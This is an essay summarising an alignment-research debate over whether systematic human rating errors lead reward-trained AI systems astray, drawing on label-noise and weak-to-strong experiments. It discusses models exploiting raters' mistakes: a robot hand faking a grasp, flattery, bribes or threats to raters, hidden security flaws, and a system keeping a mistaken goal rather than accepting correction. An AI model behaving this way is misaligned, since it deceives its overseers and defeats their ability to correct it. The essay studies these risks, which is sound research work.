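In the comments on the dialogue, the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave item 20 as the standard answer to Simplicia's question. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, who posts as TurnTrout, disagreed. He pointed out that Rolnick and colleagues' networks did well even when errors were more likely between easily confused digits, and that in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, student models trained on the same supervisor's labels kept improving as they got larger. Turner concluded that item 20 doesn't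 describe an obviously lethal problem, but he still expected labelling mistakes to make some things go meaningfully wrong.

Wentworth replied that the digit experiment fits item 20. Even in the skewed versions, the right label was always at least as common as any wrong one. When the right label and a wrong one were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, as expected if the network learns whichever label is most common. If most raters make the same mistake about some input, the network should learn the mistake.

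Turner answered that mislabelling a digit often, but less than half the time, is also a regular and easily described error. If such errors were harmful in themselves, accuracy should have fallen noticeably as they became more frequent, but it hardly fell. Turner also thought a network would inevitably answer "7" for images that people mostly label "7", because an output has no meaning apart from the labels people attach to it.

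Wentworth attributed the flat accuracy to the test counting only the network's top answer. If annotators label a fifth of all ones as sevens, a well-trained network's top answer for a clear "1" is still right, but it would be wrong about 20% of the time if it drew its answers at random according to its probabilities.

Turner has a good case against the wording of item 20, since an error can be perfectly predictable in the aggregate and still leave a classifier's answers unchanged. But the experiment can't show that biased ratings are harmless. Language models usually draw their words at random from their output probabilities, and a reward model outputs a score, which shifts even if only a minority of ratings are biased. Even in classification, a minority of wrong labels can change the most common label if the input is ambiguous.

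### A steeper decline than the top-label account predicts

Turner also objected that Wentworth's explanation didn't fit the measurements. If only the most common label mattered, accuracy should have stayed flat in the experiments with uniform noise, because the right label was the most common at every noise level. But in one of the graphs, accuracy fell steadily, and so did top-5 accuracy, which counts how often the right class is among the network's top five guesses.

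Another commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to average out the errors. Rolnick and colleagues' simulation of an infinitely large batch supports this. It removed sampling error, and accuracy on digits didn't fall.

The steeper decline therefore shows that the top-label account is incomplete, since that account describes what a network learns from unlimited data. This gives the optimists little support, because more data would offset random errors but would only reinforce a mistake that most raters make.

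### Shared mistakes and copied mistakes

The two sides also read the weak-to-strong results differently. Wentworth made a rough estimate from the graphs for language tasks, taking a supervisor that was right 60% of the time. The student agreed with about 90% of the supervisor's right answers and, for a middling size of student, about 70% of its wrong ones. That makes the student wrong on 34% of all questions:

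- 6 percentage points come from questions that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong (10% of 60%).
- 28 points come from questions that both got wrong (70% of 40%).

Wentworth attributed the 28 points to students learning their supervisors' errors, and concluded that this was already the main obstacle to better performance.

Another commenter objected that this assumes the student would otherwise have answered all of those questions correctly. Some questions are hard for both models, and the models can share quirks, so they would make some of the same mistakes even if both learned only from correct labels. This is clearest when the student is about as capable as its supervisor, because it would make much the same mistakes whatever labels it was given, and their agreement would not be evidence of copying.

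To separate the two causes, one needs to know how the student does on the same questions after training on correct labels. If it still missed 40% of the questions the supervisor gets wrong, 16 of the 28 points would remain, and copying would explain only 12. The agreement graphs Wentworth used don't contain this comparison.

Turner emphasised that larger, more capable students agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes. The commenter who had criticised Wentworth's estimate thought the best reason to doubt this trend's relevance was a result in the paper's appendix, where students copied heavily once the errors were easy to predict. Human mistakes may be easier to predict than those of small models.

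Another commenter argued that developers could probably keep performance from falling as student models grow by stopping training at the right moment. But they might have to stop earlier and earlier, so performance would level off. Even this isn't guaranteed, because it depends on whether increasing model size speeds up learning the errors more than learning the task. The commenter was more worried about rewards based on outcomes, and proposed training models of increasing size on video games with exploitable bugs. If exploiting a bug earns more reward than playing properly, the most capable models might be worst at the intended game.

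### Predicting the rater or sharing the rater's concepts

Davis answered Wentworth with a distinction from Paul Christiano's *Two Kinds of Generalization* (2015). Christiano imagines two systems that label videos. One predicts which label a human rater would give. The other connects videos and descriptions in roughly the way a human brain does, so it uses concepts like the rater's. Davis describes the first as "reasoning about" the human and the second as "reasoning with" the human.

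Both systems fit the training labels where raters are reliable, but they differ where raters can be misled. For example, a video might show only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. The system that predicts people's answers may label it "apple", because some people would take the money. The system with human-like concepts would not, because the video shows a written message and no apple. A program that used the first system to search for the videos most likely to be labelled "apple" would find bribes and threats.

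Ordinary training data may not determine whether a network becomes a predictor of people or a system with human-like concepts. Christiano suggests that it depends on what the learning method treats as simple. A search for the shortest program would tend to find the predictor, while a search for a small circuit would tend to find the system with human-like concepts. Davis therefore considers this an empirical question about how networks generalise. An argument about perfect learning and perfect maximisation can't settle it, because real training includes pretraining, penalties and early stopping.

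Wentworth, writing in Doomimir's voice, replied that it doesn't take great intelligence to work out that a bribe affects a rater. The example was a simulated robot hand that Amodei and colleagues trained on human judgments in 2017. It learned to hover between the camera and a ball so it appeared to be grasping the ball. Wentworth also reported hearing from people who train language models that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more, but gave no data.

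Davis pointed out that the robot hand learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from predicting human text. Training on ratings then changes the model comparatively little, partly because of the usual penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Davis cited an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020) in which people liked the summaries more when this penalty was first weakened, but less as it was weakened further, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Small moves away from the starting model were safe, and people could see when it had gone too far.

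Wentworth objected that the experiment measured only how far the reward model departed from human ratings, because the people who judged the summaries couldn't have revealed mistakes that people make. Wentworth also argued that pretraining on internet text teaches a model a great deal about how people can be misled, so it should make raters easier to exploit.

A later comment in the thread added that the penalty does not distinguish good behaviour from bad. It is large for text that the pretrained model would be very unlikely to produce, and threats and promises are common on the web. If a behaviour has probability p in the pretrained model's responses, switching to it entirely incurs a penalty of at least log(1/p) in the usual units. That minimum is 3.0 for flattery that appears in 5% of responses and 13.8 for a trick that appears in one response in a million. The penalty therefore gives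 some protection against exotic strategies but little against common human failings, which are also the ones that raters are likely to reward.

Davis accepts that training on ratings will produce some flattery, but finds this much less alarming than a model that spontaneously bribes or threatens its raters. Wentworth replies that bribes and threats don't work well on raters today, because raters know the model can't carry them out. Misleading a rater is easier, and harder to notice afterwards.

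### Knowing what the raters meant

A capable model might recognise that some ratings are mistakes, a possibility Wentworth discussed with Roger Dearnaley, another writer on alignment, in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*. Dearnaley described a language model that already has roughly human values, knows that its goals are imperfect and is willing to revise them. If the training data brought it close to what its developers wanted, it could work out where the data were wrong and correct itself. Dearnaley considers "do what my creators intend" a natural target for such a model, but he thinks the selfish goals it could pick up from human text are another.

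Wentworth replied that knowing what the developers intended doesn't give a system any reason to do it. If a few mislabelled examples left an AI system with a goal that a world full of paperclips would satisfy best, the system might understand that the goal came from a mistake. But correcting the mistake would lead to fewer paperclips, which would be worse by the system's own standards.

Du and colleagues' arithmetic network often computed the correct digit and then overrode it with a memorised wrong one, which shows that a network can contain the right answer without giving it. But this network had no goals and couldn't revise its own training, so the result doesn't rule out the self-correction that Dearnaley describes. Dearnaley's argument depends on the model already wanting to be corrected, which is a large part of what alignment is meant to achieve.

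### When most raters are wrong

On Wentworth's reading of the digit experiment, it matters how often most raters make the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are rare on easy material like the CIFAR-10 photographs and more common on tasks that require expertise. For example, crowd workers' majority votes on the tweets often differed from the expert's labels.

Wentworth listed further cases in which almost every rater could be wrong:

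- The raters, and perhaps the experts too, share a false belief. The model may have read enough to know better, but it earns more by repeating the belief.
- An answer has detailed citations that nobody has time to check.
- A recommendation works well at first and does serious harm decades later, as leaded petrol did.

These are hypothetical examples, but they are ordinary ones, and hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't correct any of them.

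Another commenter described how such errors could become more common as a model improves. Suppose people reward a programming model for code in which they find no security flaws. While the model is weak, the flaws in its code are easy to spot and the ratings are mostly right. Once its code is too advanced for reviewers to check reliably, code with flaws they can't find gets the same top rating as flawless code. The error rate on today's outputs is therefore a poor guide to the rate on later ones, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

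Davis replied to such worries that researchers can study today's systems and fix problems as they appear, and that this process hasn't yet failed. Wentworth asked how anyone would know if it had, since fixing errors depends on noticing them, and raters and developers don't notice these. Studying them requires a standard of correctness better than the training labels. Wentworth praised the weak-to-strong experiments for having one, but disagreed with how the results were presented.

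### Whether average accuracy measures the harm

Simplicia's question compares a small loss of accuracy with a catastrophe, but accuracy is averaged over a fixed set of examples, and a system that searches for high scores doesn't choose typical ones.

Suppose 1% of a language model's responses have a hidden flaw that makes most raters prefer them to any sound response. A reward model that predicts the raters' majority perfectly, and makes no other mistakes, picks the wrong response from a random pair only when exactly one of the two is flawed. This happens about 2% of the time, so the reward model's accuracy is about 98%. If a developer uses it to choose the best of 100 responses, it chooses a flawed one whenever at least one is present, which happens 63% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it almost always chooses a flawed one.

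If the same 2% of comparisons were wrong at random, the errors would favor no kind of response, and with enough data they would barely affect which response is chosen. The argument from systematic errors is the pessimists' best reply to Simplicia because it requires neither a high error rate nor a very intelligent system. It works only if the flawed responses score above all the sound ones. The example also doesn't show that the result is fatal, since the hidden flaw could be an invented citation or something far worse.

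The last step of Yudkowsky's argument assumes a system that maximises what it has learned, and Davis doubts that current training produces one. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward, which is different from giving it a desire for reward. Davis compares this to a person who avoids heroin because they don't want to become someone who craves it. If good behaviour is rewarded early and consistently, a model might keep to it even when cheating would earn a higher score. On this view, mistaken ratings do limited damage as long as they are rare in the situations the model meets during training. Wentworth's side expects developers to train models to pursue goals more and more effectively because customers want that, which would make the search for high scores more thorough.

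Other readers of the dialogue asked how many errors a powerful system could safely make. One noted that the roughly 90% accuracy in the digit experiment would be far too low for a system that acts a vast number of times. Even if each decision had only a one in a thousand chance of disaster, independent of the others, the system would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions safely.

Another reader doubted that the errors would be independent. A person who suddenly concluded that they should do something terrible would wonder why this decision was so unlike their others, and a system that reflects on its own beliefs might do the same. This check would help against isolated mistakes but less against a consistent bias, because each biased decision would look like the previous ones.

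### Limiting what flawed labels can teach

Later writers have tried to work out when a learner corrects its teacher's mistakes and how to keep it from copying them. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a November 2025 LessWrong post with the same title as the paper by Burns and colleagues, compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. If the typos are mostly ungrammatical and the reader considers only grammatical sentences, the reader learns almost the same things as from a corrected edition, but a reader who could predict the typos would learn them too.

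The post argues that imitating a teacher exactly takes much more ability than matching the teacher's performance, just as a computer must be much more powerful than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. This could explain why moderately stronger students don't simply copy their teachers. But the post predicts that students will copy once the gap is large enough and there are enough labels, and sooner if their pretraining data include many of the teacher's outputs. Burns and colleagues gave a similar warning about human supervisors.

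Its proposed remedy is to treat each label as weak evidence and limit the total influence of all the labels. If every label that favours a hypothesis doubles its odds, ten labels multiply the odds by about 1,000, and with enough labels the student becomes certain of whatever the teacher consistently gets wrong. If instead the first label multiplies the odds by 2, the next by √2, the next by the square root of that, and so on, the combined factor never exceeds 4. A student with strong reasons to reject the teacher's error can then keep rejecting it, however often the teacher repeats it.

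The same limit restricts what the student can learn from the teacher's correct labels, so the method works only if the student already knows most of what it needs. The post doesn't claim to offer more hope of reaching superhuman performance. It leaves open the formal details and how a developer should decide how much total influence to give human judgments.

Geoffrey Irving's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) addresses this problem in methods for helping people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As the title suggests, the aim is to find methods that still work when human judges make some systematic errors. The example of choosing among 100 responses shows how demanding this is. A guarantee that judges are wrong on at most 1% of typical questions would not be enough if the system being judged could influence which questions they see. The limit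 would have to hold for the questions and answers the system produces after training, or the method would have to prevent the system from finding cases the judges get wrong.
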